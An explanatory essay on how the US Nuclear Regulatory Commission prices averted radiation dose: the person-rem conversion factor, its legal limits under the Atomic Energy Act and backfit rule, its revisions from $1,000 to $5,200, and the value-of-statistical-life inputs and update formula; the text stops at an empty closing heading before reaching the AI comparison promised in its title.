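# The dollar value of averted radiation dose in NRC safety decisions, and whether AI harms can be priced the same way

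## Radiation dose, safety law and when the NRC may weigh costs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors and other uses of radioactive material. It regularly has to decide whether a safety improvement, such as a better filter or a second backup pump, is worth its price. The price is in dollars but the benefit is a lower radiation dose, so the NRC uses a conversion factor, a fixed dollar amount for each unit of dose that a population avoids. In *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (2022), the NRC put the factor at $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. Pricing the harms of artificial intelligence the same way would require a counterpart for each part of this method, including the unit of harm and the law that limits where the NRC may use the factor.

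### Rem, person-rem and collective dose

American regulators measure radiation dose in rem, a unit that weights the energy tissue absorbs by the biological damage that type of radiation causes. One sievert, the international unit, equals 100 rem, and a millirem is a thousandth of a rem. Since 1991 the NRC has used "effective" dose, which uses correction factors to convert any exposure, even one confined to a single organ, into the whole-body dose that would carry the same risk.

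The person-rem is the unit of collective dose, which is everyone's dose added together. If a release gives 10,000 people 0.01 rem each, the collective dose is 100 person-rem. At $5,200 per person-rem, a device certain to prevent that release would have a health benefit worth $520,000.

The total would also be 100 person-rem if 100 people received 1 rem each, or if one person received 100 rem. Whether it makes sense to treat those cases alike depends on what radiation does to the body.

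### Two kinds of harm

Large doses of radiation injure tissue directly, causing skin burns or radiation sickness. These effects do not occur below a threshold dose, so a regulator can prevent them by keeping everyone under it. With cancer, by contrast, the dose affects the probability that a person will develop the disease but not how severe it is. Radiation specialists call such random effects stochastic.

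Someone who receives 100 rem all at once may well fall ill within hours, but if 10,000 people each receive 0.01 rem, none of them will. Both cases total 100 person-rem, so a calculation based only on person-rem would treat them the same. The NRC therefore expects the conversion factor to apply where many people receive low doses that together produce a calculated excess of cancers.

The linear no-threshold model (LNT) justifies adding people's doses together, even when the doses are low. It assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. If each rem adds a probability *r* of fatal cancer, a person with dose *d* has an added risk of *r* × *d*. The expected number of fatal cancers among everyone exposed is then *r* times the collective dose, which is the sum of their individual doses. This number doesn't depend on how the dose was spread across people. If risk were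 not proportional to dose, two populations with the same person-rem could have different expected numbers of cancers.

When the NRC last overhauled its radiation standards, in 1991, it assumed this linear relationship for the exposures usual in radiation work. Scientists still argue over the evidence at very low doses. In its July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC concluded that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model may lead to overly conservative protection at those doses.

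Converting expected cancers into dollars also requires the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $9 million. The NRC stresses that the VSL is not a price on any particular person's life. The conversion factor is the VSL multiplied by the risk of fatal cancer per person-rem.

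### Limits, and the duty to go below them

The NRC did not derive its radiation dose limits from a cost-benefit calculation. For workers, the 1991 standards set the dose limit for random effects so that the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the mortality risk for workers in industries without radiation.

Besides staying under the dose limits, licensees must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which the NRC's regulations define as making every reasonable effort to hold exposures as far below the limits as is practical. What is practical depends on the available technology, the cost of an improvement compared with its benefit to health, and wider social considerations, including the public interest in using nuclear energy. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, described the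 two standards as working together, with the limits setting a maximum dose and ALARA pushing doses below it. The NRC now proposes to remove ALARA and keep the public and occupational dose limits, but with new ways for licensees to exceed some of them under certain conditions.

So the definition of ALARA already includes economics. For requirements that the NRC imposes on plants to prevent accidents, statute determines whether the agency may consider cost at all, and it took a lawsuit to settle that question.

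### The two tiers of the Atomic Energy Act

The NRC's powers over reactor safety come from the Atomic Energy Act. Section 182(a) requires the agency to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Section 161 also allows it to set any standards it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health or minimize danger. The dispute over costs arose from backfits, which are new requirements imposed on an already approved plant or design.

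The first backfit rule, from 1970, allowed the regulator to order changes that would provide substantial additional protection, with no cost test. By the end of the 1970s hardly anyone defended it. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident complained that the rule had not forced the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, an NRC task force complained instead that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and that some might have made plants less safe. That year the NRC issued a new rule requiring the benefits of a backfit to justify its costs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act forbade the agency from considering cost in any backfit decision.

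The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. Writing for the court in *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Circuit Judge Mikva (1987) read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must determine what adequate protection requires and impose it regardless of cost. Measures beyond adequate protection are optional, so the agency may consider cost when deciding whether to order them, "even to the extent of conducting strict cost-benefit analyses."

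In defending the 1985 rule, the NRC's lawyers accepted that a plant could not escape an existing adequate-protection standard by saying it couldn't afford to comply. But they argued that the agency could consider costs when deciding whether to tighten the standard. The rule failed because the court held that the NRC could not consider costs at either stage. Otherwise, costs could determine how much protection the NRC required, even if the agency ignored them in enforcement.

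Mikva conceded that the statutory text alone did not settle the matter, since "adequate" implies some discretion, and that the Supreme Court precedent he relied on was narrower than the principle he drew from it. That 1961 case concerned whether money already spent on a half-built plant could influence its operating license. The Commission's own 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee plant was more persuasive. It had reasoned that people's need for a reactor's power does not make the reactor safer. Judge Williams, concurring, declined to join the discussion of section 182(a) because he saw no dispute between the parties about its scope. The question is now closed in practice. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) recorded that the NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to follow the opinion and that the same court upheld the new version.

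The court made clear that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, but it gave no measure of adequacy and left the NRC to decide what the term does mean. This gives the agency a good deal of power over its own cost-benefit work. The dollar value of dose may decide whether a measure goes ahead if the NRC classes it as an extra, but is irrelevant to that decision if the NRC classes the measure as necessary for adequate protection.

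### The backfit test today

The current rule is section 50.109 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Backfitting*). It allows the NRC to require a backfit only after an analysis shows a "substantial increase" in overall protection that justifies the costs.

These are separate requirements. A modification might cost $10,000 and avert 10 person-rem, worth $52,000. Its benefit would be about five times its cost, but the NRC still could not impose it as a backfit if the gain in protection were not substantial. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "substantial." Under the rule, the NRC also considers factors other than averted dose, including workers' exposure, plant downtime, added complexity that might itself affect safety, and the burden on the agency's own staff.

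The test does not apply in three situations:

- The change brings a plant into compliance with its license, with NRC rules or orders, or with the owner's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection, in which case the NRC must require it.
- The NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

The last of these was a direct response to the 1987 decision. Cost can still play a limited role when several methods would all achieve adequate protection. The plant's owner can ordinarily choose among them, and if the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost but may not choose a cheaper method that falls short of adequate protection.

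### Where the NRC uses the dollar value

Backfits are only one of the places where averted dose meets a price. The NRC described the following uses in 2022.

| Use | What the calculation helps to decide | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory analyses | Whether a proposed requirement is worth its cost, compared with the alternatives | NRC policy and White House orders |
| Backfit analyses | Whether the added protection justifies the cost of changing an approved plant or design | The backfit rule |
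| Environmental reviews of severe accidents | Whether design changes or other measures to reduce accident risk are worth adopting | National Environmental Policy Act |
| Routine releases | Whether a reactor needs more equipment to clean its liquid and gaseous waste | Appendix I to 10 CFR Part 50 |
| Dose reduction for workers | Whether a further cut in dose is reasonable under ALARA | 10 CFR Part 20 |

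How much the dollar value matters varies considerably from row to row. A regulatory analysis informs the NRC's decision, but its recommendation is not binding. Only the routine-release rule includes a dollar value in the regulations themselves, and that value is still the $1,000 per person-rem that the agency adopted as an interim measure in 1975. Under this rule, a plant need not add equipment to reduce its yearly releases below 3 millirem for liquids and 5 millirem for gases if doing so would cost more than $1,000 for each person-rem averted among people within 50 miles.

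The NRC lets plants choose their own dollar value for averting worker dose. It has observed that reactor operators value a person-rem more highly than it does because of staffing constraints and labor costs. A worker close to the dose limit is hard to schedule, so avoiding the dose saves the operator money, apart from any effect on health.

The environmental row results from another lawsuit. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions and the alternatives to them. In 1989 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, directed the NRC to consider design alternatives for severe accidents before issuing reactor operating licenses. The agency then used the dollar value of dose to screen those alternatives.

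### Who requires the analyses

The NRC's own binding regulation requires it to analyze backfits, and Congress requires it to study environmental alternatives. Regulatory analyses are required by agency policy, which is less binding. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis*, a web page last updated in March 2026, the policy always requires one when the agency expects an action to affect the industry's resources. Such actions include bulletins, orders and regulatory guides as well as formal rules.

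This policy reflects half a century of presidential orders that the NRC followed voluntarily. President Ford encouraged agencies to compare the costs and benefits of new requirements, and the NRC adopted guidelines for doing so in 1977. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 directed agencies not to act unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs White House review of regulations. As an independent agency, the NRC was exempt from the Reagan and Clinton orders, but it wrote its procedures to match their intent.

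Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed in February 2025, ended the exemption. It changes the definition of "agency" in the Clinton order to include the independent regulators, except for the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). These regulators must now send significant proposed and final rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House's regulatory review office, before publishing them. A rule can count as significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or if it raises novel legal or policy issues.

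In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, OIRA's acting administrator, Clark (2025), named the NRC among the newly covered agencies and gave them until April 21, 2025 to comply in full. He directed them to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. OIRA can send back a draft rule if its analysis is inadequate or it conflicts with the president's priorities, and an agency may not publish a significant rule until OIRA's review has ended.

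The two tiers remain in place, because an executive order cannot override the Atomic Energy Act and Order 14215 applies only so far as the law allows. However, Clark instructed agencies that they generally have to analyze a rule's effects even where a statute bars them from deciding on cost-benefit grounds, because the public benefits from seeing the likely consequences. The NRC may therefore have to estimate the costs of an adequate-protection measure that it must impose regardless of cost. There is some risk that a large estimate will influence people who are not supposed to consider it.

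The NRC's web page, which still says the agency is not bound by Order 12866 and complies voluntarily, is out of date. Both the July 2026 radiation proposal and an NRC final rule on reactor designs already authorized by other departments include a section on Order 12866 as amended by Order 14215. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) notes that OIRA's authority also extends to guidance. Outside the routine-release rule, the conversion factor exists only in guidance, so the NRC may have to submit its next revision of the dollar value of a person-rem to the White House before issuing it.

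## How the dollar value was set and revised, 1975 to 2022

The NRC first put a dollar value on a person-rem in its routine-release rule, which used $1,000. The agency did not derive that figure from any estimate of risk. The question of a dollar value arose in 1974, at a hearing on how far reactors should have to cut their ordinary liquid and gaseous releases. The studies in the hearing record valued a person-rem at between $10 and $980.

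According to the NRC's 1995 account, the Commission (the panel of up to five members that heads the agency) found no consensus in the record and no adequate basis for a specific figure. It noted that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values that are difficult to quantify." It then adopted $1,000 as an interim measure, slightly above the highest estimate it had received. The rule also sets $1,000 for a person-rem to the thyroid alone. Values based on cancer risk would have been lower for the thyroid than for the whole body, because a rem to that one gland is far less dangerous.

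Setting the value above every published estimate changed little. Extra waste-treatment equipment generally cost so much per person-rem averted that, in the NRC staff's view, even a value several times higher would have left plant designs much the same.

### How an interim value became standard

In 1977 the NRC's guidelines recommended valuing each person-rem averted by a proposed change at $1,000, "or other agreed upon value." The agency did not agree on another value for 18 years. In 1982 it began using $1,000 to rank unresolved safety problems. Its 1983 handbook recommended that analysts try a range of values that included $1,000, but in practice that figure became the standard. A 1985 study used it to screen eighty possible changes to a General Electric reactor design. In the reviews that followed the Limerick ruling, the staff looked further at any design alternative that cost no more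 than ten times its benefit, at $1,000 per person-rem, but none led to a design change.

The Commission once proposed the value as general policy. In May 1983 it issued interim safety goals for a two-year trial, setting targets for limiting the risk of death from severe reactor accidents. The policy called for comparing the benefits and costs of further risk reductions at $1,000 per person-rem, as one consideration among several. The Commission set the figure in 1983 dollars and said it would adjust it for inflation. Commenters proposed values from about $100 upward, and those who thought $1,000 too low did not suggest a number. The Commission dropped the value from the final policy in August 1986. The staff kept using $1,000 but did not adjust it for inflation.

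Until October 1985, the $1,000 covered only health effects. That month the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official, sent the commissioners a memorandum redefining it to cover all losses outside the plant, including property. The amount stayed the same, so any allowance for contaminated land and buildings implicitly lowered the value placed on health.

### 1995: $2,000, for health alone

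By the 1990s the disagreement over the right value was even wider than it had been in 1975. The Health Physics Society, the professional body for radiation protection specialists, recommended $40 to $200 per person-rem in 1993. In an NRC consultation on cleaning up closed nuclear sites, one commenter wanted $50,000. The NRC accepted that no figure would please everyone and chose a simple formula that it could apply to many kinds of decision. It multiplied a VSL of $3 million by a risk coefficient of 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem, which included an allowance for nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects:

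$3,000,000 × 0.00073 = $2,190

Rounding to the nearest thousand gave $2,000. (The NRC first rounded the coefficient to 7 in 10,000 and got $2,100, which also rounds to $2,000.) Consumer prices nearly tripled between 1975 and 1995, so $2,000 in 1995 was worth less than the $1,000 the Commission had chosen in 1975.

The NRC also began discounting, which means giving less weight to benefits the further in the future they fall. Under the old policy, averting one person-rem a year for 20 years was worth 20 × $1,000 = $20,000. Under the new one, with a discount rate of 7 percent a year above inflation, the 20 years counted as only about 10.6 years' worth of benefit:

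$2,000 × (1 − 1.07⁻²⁰) / 0.07 ≈ $21,200

So the doubling raised the total by just 6 percent. The NRC called the net effect "a wash" for most applications, but the effect depends heavily on how long a safety improvement lasts. For improvements that last 40 years, the length of a reactor's initial license, the 1995 revision cut the value of averted dose by a third, from $40,000 to about $26,700.

Removing property damage from the conversion factor had a larger effect on the analysis of severe accidents. The NRC removed it mainly because property losses do not rise and fall with dose. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island caused almost no property damage outside the plant, while a release in the United States like Chernobyl's would probably have cost billions of dollars. Including property in the factor also overstated the benefit of averting dose where no property was at risk, as with routine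 exposure of workers, and it was unnecessary because property losses are already measured in dollars.

Analysts would now estimate property losses separately and add them to the health benefit. To illustrate, the NRC assumed property losses of $3,000 per person-rem. The 20-year benefit then rose to about $53,000, more than two and a half times the $20,000 under the old policy. Nearly all of the increase came from counting property separately.

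The split matters most when an accident develops slowly. If a damaged reactor releases radioactive material only after a long delay, the authorities have time to keep people away from contaminated areas and food. The population then receives a small dose, so preventing the accident averts few person-rem, but the land may still be unusable. An analyst who multiplied the averted dose by $1,000 and treated the result as covering property would have missed most of the loss.

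### The 2015 draft and the final $5,200

The 1995 value had no base year and no provision for inflation. The NRC planned to change it only if new inputs moved the rounded figure by at least $1,000, and the value stayed at $2,000 for 26 years. The staff began researching other agencies' VSLs in 2009. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, the NRC also reviewed how it accounts for property damage and other economic losses from a large release. The staff asked in August 2012 to continue updating the conversion factor, and the Commission agreed in March 2013, according to the NRC's 2022 announcement.

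In its August 2015 draft, the NRC proposed $5,100, using a VSL of $9.0 million and a coefficient of 5.7 in 10,000. In response to comments, it then adopted a coefficient of 5.8 in 10,000 from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA):

$9,000,000 × 0.00058 = $5,220

The revised value, rounded to two significant figures, was $5,200 in 2014 dollars. Consumer prices more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2014, so after adjusting for inflation, the new value is only about a fifth higher than the original $1,000.

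Changing the coefficient raised the conversion factor by only $100 but narrowed what the factor covers. The draft coefficient included nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects, while the EPA coefficient includes only deaths. Analysts therefore have to value nonfatal illness separately. When the NRC published the final report in 2022, its staff was still writing detailed guidance on how to do that for nonfatal cancers.

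### The public comments

The NRC received 11 submissions on the draft, which it divided into 38 comments. They came from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association; the plant operator Exelon; the Union of Concerned Scientists; the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank that works on cost-benefit analysis; and several individuals.

Industry and its critics both objected to the draft's risk coefficient. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the coefficient was supposed to include nonfatal cancers, yet was slightly lower than the National Academy of Sciences' estimate for deaths alone. The Nuclear Energy Institute and Exelon asked for evidence to support the draft's assertion that the choice of coefficient made no practical difference. The Institute for Policy Integrity disputed that assertion. It took the EPA's coefficient for deaths, added an estimate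 of hereditary effects, raised the total by 20 percent for nonfatal cancers and arrived at $6,696 per person-rem. The NRC responded by adopting the EPA coefficient without those additions. This made the coefficient consistent with the VSL, which also concerns only deaths, but did not address the point that counting only deaths undervalues the full harm from a person-rem.

The Nuclear Energy Institute and Exelon recommended rounding the value to one significant digit, which would have made it $5,000. They argued that a second digit might be "nothing but window dressing," because early estimates of a requirement's cost are typically accurate only to an order of magnitude. The NRC kept two digits so that the value could rise gradually with prices and incomes instead of in $1,000 steps. The Union of Concerned Scientists supported using two digits but asked the NRC to make clear that the value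 could not really be known that precisely.

The industry had more success in opposing the schedule for future reviews. The draft called for the NRC to reconsider the VSL and the risk coefficient about every five years. The Nuclear Energy Institute and Exelon objected that revising guidance and regulations so often would be a burden and make planning harder, and they proposed that the size of the change should trigger a review instead. The NRC deleted the five-year interval. The staff now reconsiders the inputs "periodically" and recommends an update if the conversion factor would change by more than $1,000. This threshold is sensible, but the staff has to do a review to find out whether it has been crossed. The 1995 policy also had a similar threshold and promised periodic review, and the value then stayed the same for more than two decades.

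Several individuals objected to the method itself. One calculated that discounting at 7 percent reduces $2,000 to $368 for an exposure 25 years away. The NRC answered that discounting makes costs and benefits in different years comparable, and that the choice of rate belonged in other guidance. Another commenter noted that 15 years of cancer drugs could cost $1.8 million before counting doctors, hospitals or lost caregiving. The NRC replied that its analyses estimate the cost of illness separately. A commenter from a Department of Energy project, which valued a person-rem at $11,000 to reflect labor costs, asked the NRC to let the value include those costs. The NRC said that they also belonged elsewhere in the analysis. Others held that no dollar amount could represent a death from cancer, and the NRC repeated that the VSL concerns small changes in risk.

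### Five years awaiting a vote

By September 2016, the NRC had finished a manuscript revising its conversion-factor report, NUREG-1530, with the same $5,200, VSL and risk coefficient that it eventually published. On January 30, 2017, in *Proposed Revision to NUREG-1530* (McCree 2017), the executive director for operations asked the Commission to approve the manuscript. The agency's lawyers had no objection and its finance office foresaw no financial impact. The staff expected a decision in early 2017.

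The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2017 Commission Papers* date the decision to December 13, 2021. They contain no explanation for the delay. A recalculation of the value cannot have caused it, since the numbers did not change. The commissioners' edits included modest additions, such as a reference to a 2020 staff paper on nonfatal cancers.

More likely, the paper simply sat with the commissioners. The Commission decided most of the 2017 papers on the same list within about two years, many of them within months. But it did not decide one on protecting plants against insiders until July 2021, or one on the security of radioactive sources until that December. The NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2018 Commission Papers* also show that a proposed rule on closing reactors waited until November 2021 and a final rule on guards' weapons until January 2022. The Commission seems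 to have been clearing a backlog, though this does not explain why a conversion factor was part of it.

The NRC issued a revised approval memorandum on January 25, 2022 (Vietti-Cook, 2022, *Staff Requirements*), in which it also directed the staff to begin updating the $1,000 value in the routine-release rule. It issued the final report a month later. During the comment period, the Nuclear Energy Institute had asked the NRC to delay the new value until January 2020 so that companies could prepare. The NRC declined to set a date, and the value took effect two years later than the industry had requested.

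### Whether to reopen past decisions

A conversion factor 2.6 times higher could make some rejected safety measures look worthwhile, but in 2022, as in 1995, the NRC decided not to review earlier decisions. Both times it argued that the dollar value was only one input, that decision-makers relied on other considerations when the result was close, and that the cost of modifying plants had probably risen as well. In 1995 it could also argue that discounting largely canceled the increase in most cases, but there was no such offset in 2022.

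The argument about close calls covers every decision that the new value could reverse, if averted dose is a measure's only benefit. A measure that failed at $2,000 per person-rem passes at $5,200 only if its benefit was already at least 38 percent of its cost (1 ÷ 2.6). The NRC treats a result as close when benefit and cost are within about a factor of five, which includes any measure whose benefit was at least 20 percent of its cost. If the agency decided all of these close calls on other grounds, the increase should not matter. However, the NRC says only that it "would typically" rely more on other considerations, and it gives no examples.

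The argument about costs is weaker. The Institute for Policy Integrity objected that new technology can raise incomes, and with them what people will pay for safety, while making safety equipment cheaper. The NRC presented no cost data in reply. Consumer prices rose by about 55 percent between 1995 and 2014, so the cost of a modification priced in 1995 would have had to rise nearly three times as fast to keep up with the conversion factor. The argument fails almost completely for more recent decisions, because the NRC never adjusted the $2,000 for inflation. An analysis done in 2012 compared that figure with costs at 2012 prices, and those costs would have had to rise by 160 percent by 2014 to keep up.

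The NRC staff had also evaluated the safety improvements proposed after Fukushima at $4,000 per person-rem. A measure that clearly failed the cost-benefit test at that value would probably fail at $5,200 too. The backfit rule also limits reversals of earlier decisions, because a measure that now passes the cost-benefit test must still bring a substantial increase in protection.

The NRC concluded that updated analyses would bring "little, if any, change to past regulatory decisions." That may be right, but the agency did not recalculate any past cases to support it. The Institute for Policy Integrity argued that substituting the new value would take little staff work and help the public understand the benefits of existing rules, even if no decision changed. The NRC agreed to use the new value in future reviews of existing regulations. It also refused the industry's request to exempt licensing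 cases already in progress.

The table lists the values in order.

| Year | Value per person-rem | What it covered | Discounting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1,000 | Health effects of routine releases | None | Interim choice; the record held values from $10 to $980 |
| 1983 | $1,000 in 1983 dollars | Risk of death from severe accidents | None | Trial safety goals; dropped from the final policy in 1986 |
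| 1985 | $1,000 | All losses outside the plant, including property | None | Staff memorandum redefining the existing value |
| 1995 | $2,000, no base year | Fatal and nonfatal cancers and hereditary effects | 7 percent a year | $3 million × 7.3 in 10,000, rounded to the nearest thousand |
| 2022 | $5,200 in 2014 dollars | Fatal cancers only | Yes, at rates set in separate guidance | $9.0 million × 5.8 in 10,000, rounded to two figures |

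## The value of a statistical life and the yearly update

The $9.0 million VSL in the NRC's formula is based mostly on evidence about how much more American workers earn for doing dangerous jobs, and has little to do with radiation. The NRC calculated it by averaging the values that two other agencies were using, and adjusts it every year for inflation and income.

### What the number means

The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a web page of questions and answers, gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying in the next year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Nobody would know whose death, if anyone's, the money prevented. The EPA has proposed replacing the term because it sounds like a price on individual lives. The new measure would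 give the value of reducing each person's risk by one in a million, so a VSL of $10 million would become $10 per person. The underlying studies and the total benefits would stay the same.

The $10 million is not what the group would pay to rescue a particular person from certain death, and the rate does not hold for large risks. At the same rate, a person would pay $10,000, about eight weeks' pay for the median full-time American worker, to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Removing a 1-in-10 risk would cost $1 million, which most people don't have.

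EPA rules typically reduce a person's yearly risk by 1 in 1,000 at most, and there is little reason to trust the rate for much larger reductions. The White House budget office warns agencies against applying the VSL to an identifiable person or to a very large change in anyone's risk. The NRC does not apply its conversion factor to any individual dose that could cause an early death. It expects such cases to be very rare and would handle them one at a time.

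### How economists estimate it

Small reductions in the risk of death have no direct market price, so economists infer one, most often from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $900 more a year. Workers who take it are accepting $900 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $9 million ($900 × 10,000). Actual studies estimate the pay difference statistically, using data on wages and fatal accidents across many occupations.

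Real jobs differ in more than risk, though. If a study leaves out something else that affects pay, such as how unpleasant the work is, it may count that pay as compensation for risk. The official data on deaths at work are also incomplete. Differences between workers can distort the results too. The NRC gives the example of "coolheadedness": someone who stays alert in dangerous situations may be more productive there and earn more for that reason, so a study can mistake pay for skill as compensation for risk. The error can also go the other way, because people with high earning power may give up some pay for safer jobs. According to the NRC, many researchers still consider wage studies the most promising source of estimates.

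Studies of what people pay for smoke detectors, car safety features or a house farther from a hazard also give some indication of how they value risk. These studies produce somewhat lower values than wage studies, though of the same order of magnitude. One reason is that a purchase is usually all or nothing. If someone buys a $30 smoke detector, the researcher learns only that the protection was worth at least $30 to them, when it may have been worth $300. People who buy a safety product may also differ from people who don't, and several of these studies had to infer the trade-off between price and risk instead of observing it.

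Surveys are more flexible because a researcher can ask about exactly the risk that a regulator cares about, including cancer from low doses of radiation. But respondents never have to pay the amount they name, so they have little reason to think hard about it. They also find it very hard to judge what a very small change in risk is worth to them, which is what the regulator needs to know.

Meta-analysis reduces the influence of chance by pooling the results of many studies, but if most wage studies err in the same direction, the pooled value will too. In a 2003 review that the NRC relied on, the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found values ranging from $200,000 to $69 million (in 2000 dollars) in labor-market studies from around the world. Differences in national income explain only part of this range. The highest values tended to come from Britain, and Viscusi and Aldy suspected that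 this was partly because of how those studies measured risk.

### Why $9.0 million

The Transportation Department's VSL was $9.2 million in 2013 dollars, an average based on nine meta-analyses. The NRC used the department's growth formula to bring it to $9.3 million for 2014. The EPA's value was older. It came from 26 studies, 21 of them on wages and five of them surveys, which the agency had compiled by 1997. They produced a VSL of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, which the NRC adjusted for inflation to $8.7 million. It then took the average:

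($9.3 million + $8.7 million) / 2 = $9.0 million

The NRC decided not to do its own VSL study because the other agencies had already put significant resources into theirs. It also expected its estimate to draw on the same research and come out about the same. This is reasonable for an agency whose expertise is in reactors. The choice between the two agencies' values also makes little difference, since using only the Transportation Department's VSL would give $5,400 per person-rem and using only the EPA's would give $5,000. But because agencies rely on overlapping studies, their agreement is weaker support for the number than it looks.

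The average is slightly too low because the NRC's $9.3 million leaves out inflation for 2014. The Transportation Department's formula adds only the growth in real wages, about 1.18 percent a year. Consumer prices rose 1.6 percent in 2014, according to the Idaho Department of Labor's *Consumer Price Index (CPI-U)* (2026), which reproduces the federal index. Including inflation would raise the department's value to about $9.5 million and the average to $9.1 million, just enough to move the rounded conversion factor from $5,200 to $5,300.

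A more serious weakness is that wage studies mostly measure the price of fatal accidents at work, while the NRC is pricing fatal cancers. People may pay more to avoid cancer because of the long illness and the dread. In a 2010 white paper, the EPA judged the evidence strong enough to justify a cancer premium. It also noted that many people would pay extra for a policy that protects others as well as themselves. The NRC's VSL includes neither adjustment, which suggests that it is low for radiation. On the other hand, people may pay less now to avoid a cancer that would appear decades after exposure than to avoid a fatal accident this year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has adjusted its VSL for this delay, but the NRC's calculation does not account for it.

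To account for uncertainty, the NRC has analysts repeat their calculations at $2,600 and $7,800 per person-rem, 50 percent below and above the $5,200 used for the main result. If the VSL alone accounts for the variation, this range corresponds to VSLs from $4.5 million to about $13 million, close to the $5.3 million to $13.2 million that the NRC derived from the Transportation Department's guidance. A 50 percent change also roughly matches the uncertainty in the risk coefficient. However, the range allows for only one of these errors at a time. The value would be about $13,000 with both inputs at the top of their ranges and about $1,500 with both at the bottom.

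### The update formula and its wage series

To keep the value current, the NRC uses a formula that it adapted from the Department of Homeland Security:

new value = base value × inflation × (real income growth)^0.5

Inflation here is the consumer price index for the current year divided by the index for 2014. Income growth is the same ratio for the median weekly earnings of full-time workers. The exponent is the income elasticity of the VSL, which measures how much more people will pay for safety as they get richer. With an exponent of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in real income raises the VSL by about 5 percent. The estimates the EPA reviewed ranged from 0.08 to 1.0, with a mean of about 0.5, and its science advisers approved that figure.

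The NRC's example updates the value from 2014 to mid-2016. The price index rose from 236.736 to 238.2735, a ratio of 1.0065. Weekly earnings rose from $791 to $820.50, a ratio of 1.0373.

$5,200 × 1.0065 × 1.0373^0.5 ≈ $5,330

This rounds to $5,300. But the example uses nominal earnings, meaning earnings in the dollars of each year, rather than real earnings. The NRC instructs its staff to use Bureau of Labor Statistics series LEU0252881500, and the series title in FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a table from the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service, includes the words "nominal earnings." Median earnings in the series rose from $791 in 2014 to $1,204 in 2025. The Bureau's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) lists current-dollar and constant-dollar earnings in separate columns. The NRC's report states that the Bureau uses the price index to compare earnings between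 years, which may explain the mix-up.

Growth in current-dollar earnings already includes inflation, so the written method counts inflation once in full and again, to the power 0.5, in the income term. In the NRC's two-year example, this added only $17, which disappeared in the rounding. But by 2025, prices were 36 percent higher than in 2014, according to the Idaho Department of Labor. The square root of 1.36 is about 1.17, so the written method now gives a value about 17 percent too high.

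| Calculation for 2025 | Inflation since 2014 | Income growth since 2014 | Value per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written method, with current-dollar earnings | 1.360 | 1.522 | $8,700 |
| Same method, with earnings adjusted for inflation | 1.360 | 1.119 | $7,500 |
| NRC's published update | 1.3214 | 1.1174 | $7,300 |

The first two rows are new calculations from official price and wage data, not NRC figures. They differ by about $1,200, more than the $1,000 change that the NRC treats as grounds for revising its guidance. The choice of earnings series can also determine whether the income term raises or lowers the value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that median earnings rose 1.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while prices rose 3.5 percent. Real earnings fell, so the income term should have lowered the value slightly, but it would have raised the value if calculated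 with current-dollar earnings.

The NRC staff apparently used the right series, although the written instructions still name the wrong one. Dividing average earnings from mid-2024 to mid-2025 by the 2014 average, using the constant-dollar series in FRED's *Employed full time* (2025), gives exactly the NRC's published income factor of 1.1174. The published inflation factor of 1.3214 is harder to explain, because the price index for the same twelve months gives 1.342, which would make the conversion factor $7,400.

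The mistake in the instructions probably dates from when the NRC adopted the formula. Homeland Security's VSL was $4.7 million in 1997 dollars and $6.3 million in 2007 dollars. The formula gives the $6.3 million figure with inflation-adjusted earnings but $7.1 million with current-dollar earnings, so Homeland Security seems to have applied its own formula correctly. When the NRC converted the department's VSL to 2014 dollars for comparison, it used current-dollar earnings and got $8.6 million, about $1.5 million too high. That figure was not part of the $9.0 million average.

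### What the factor is now

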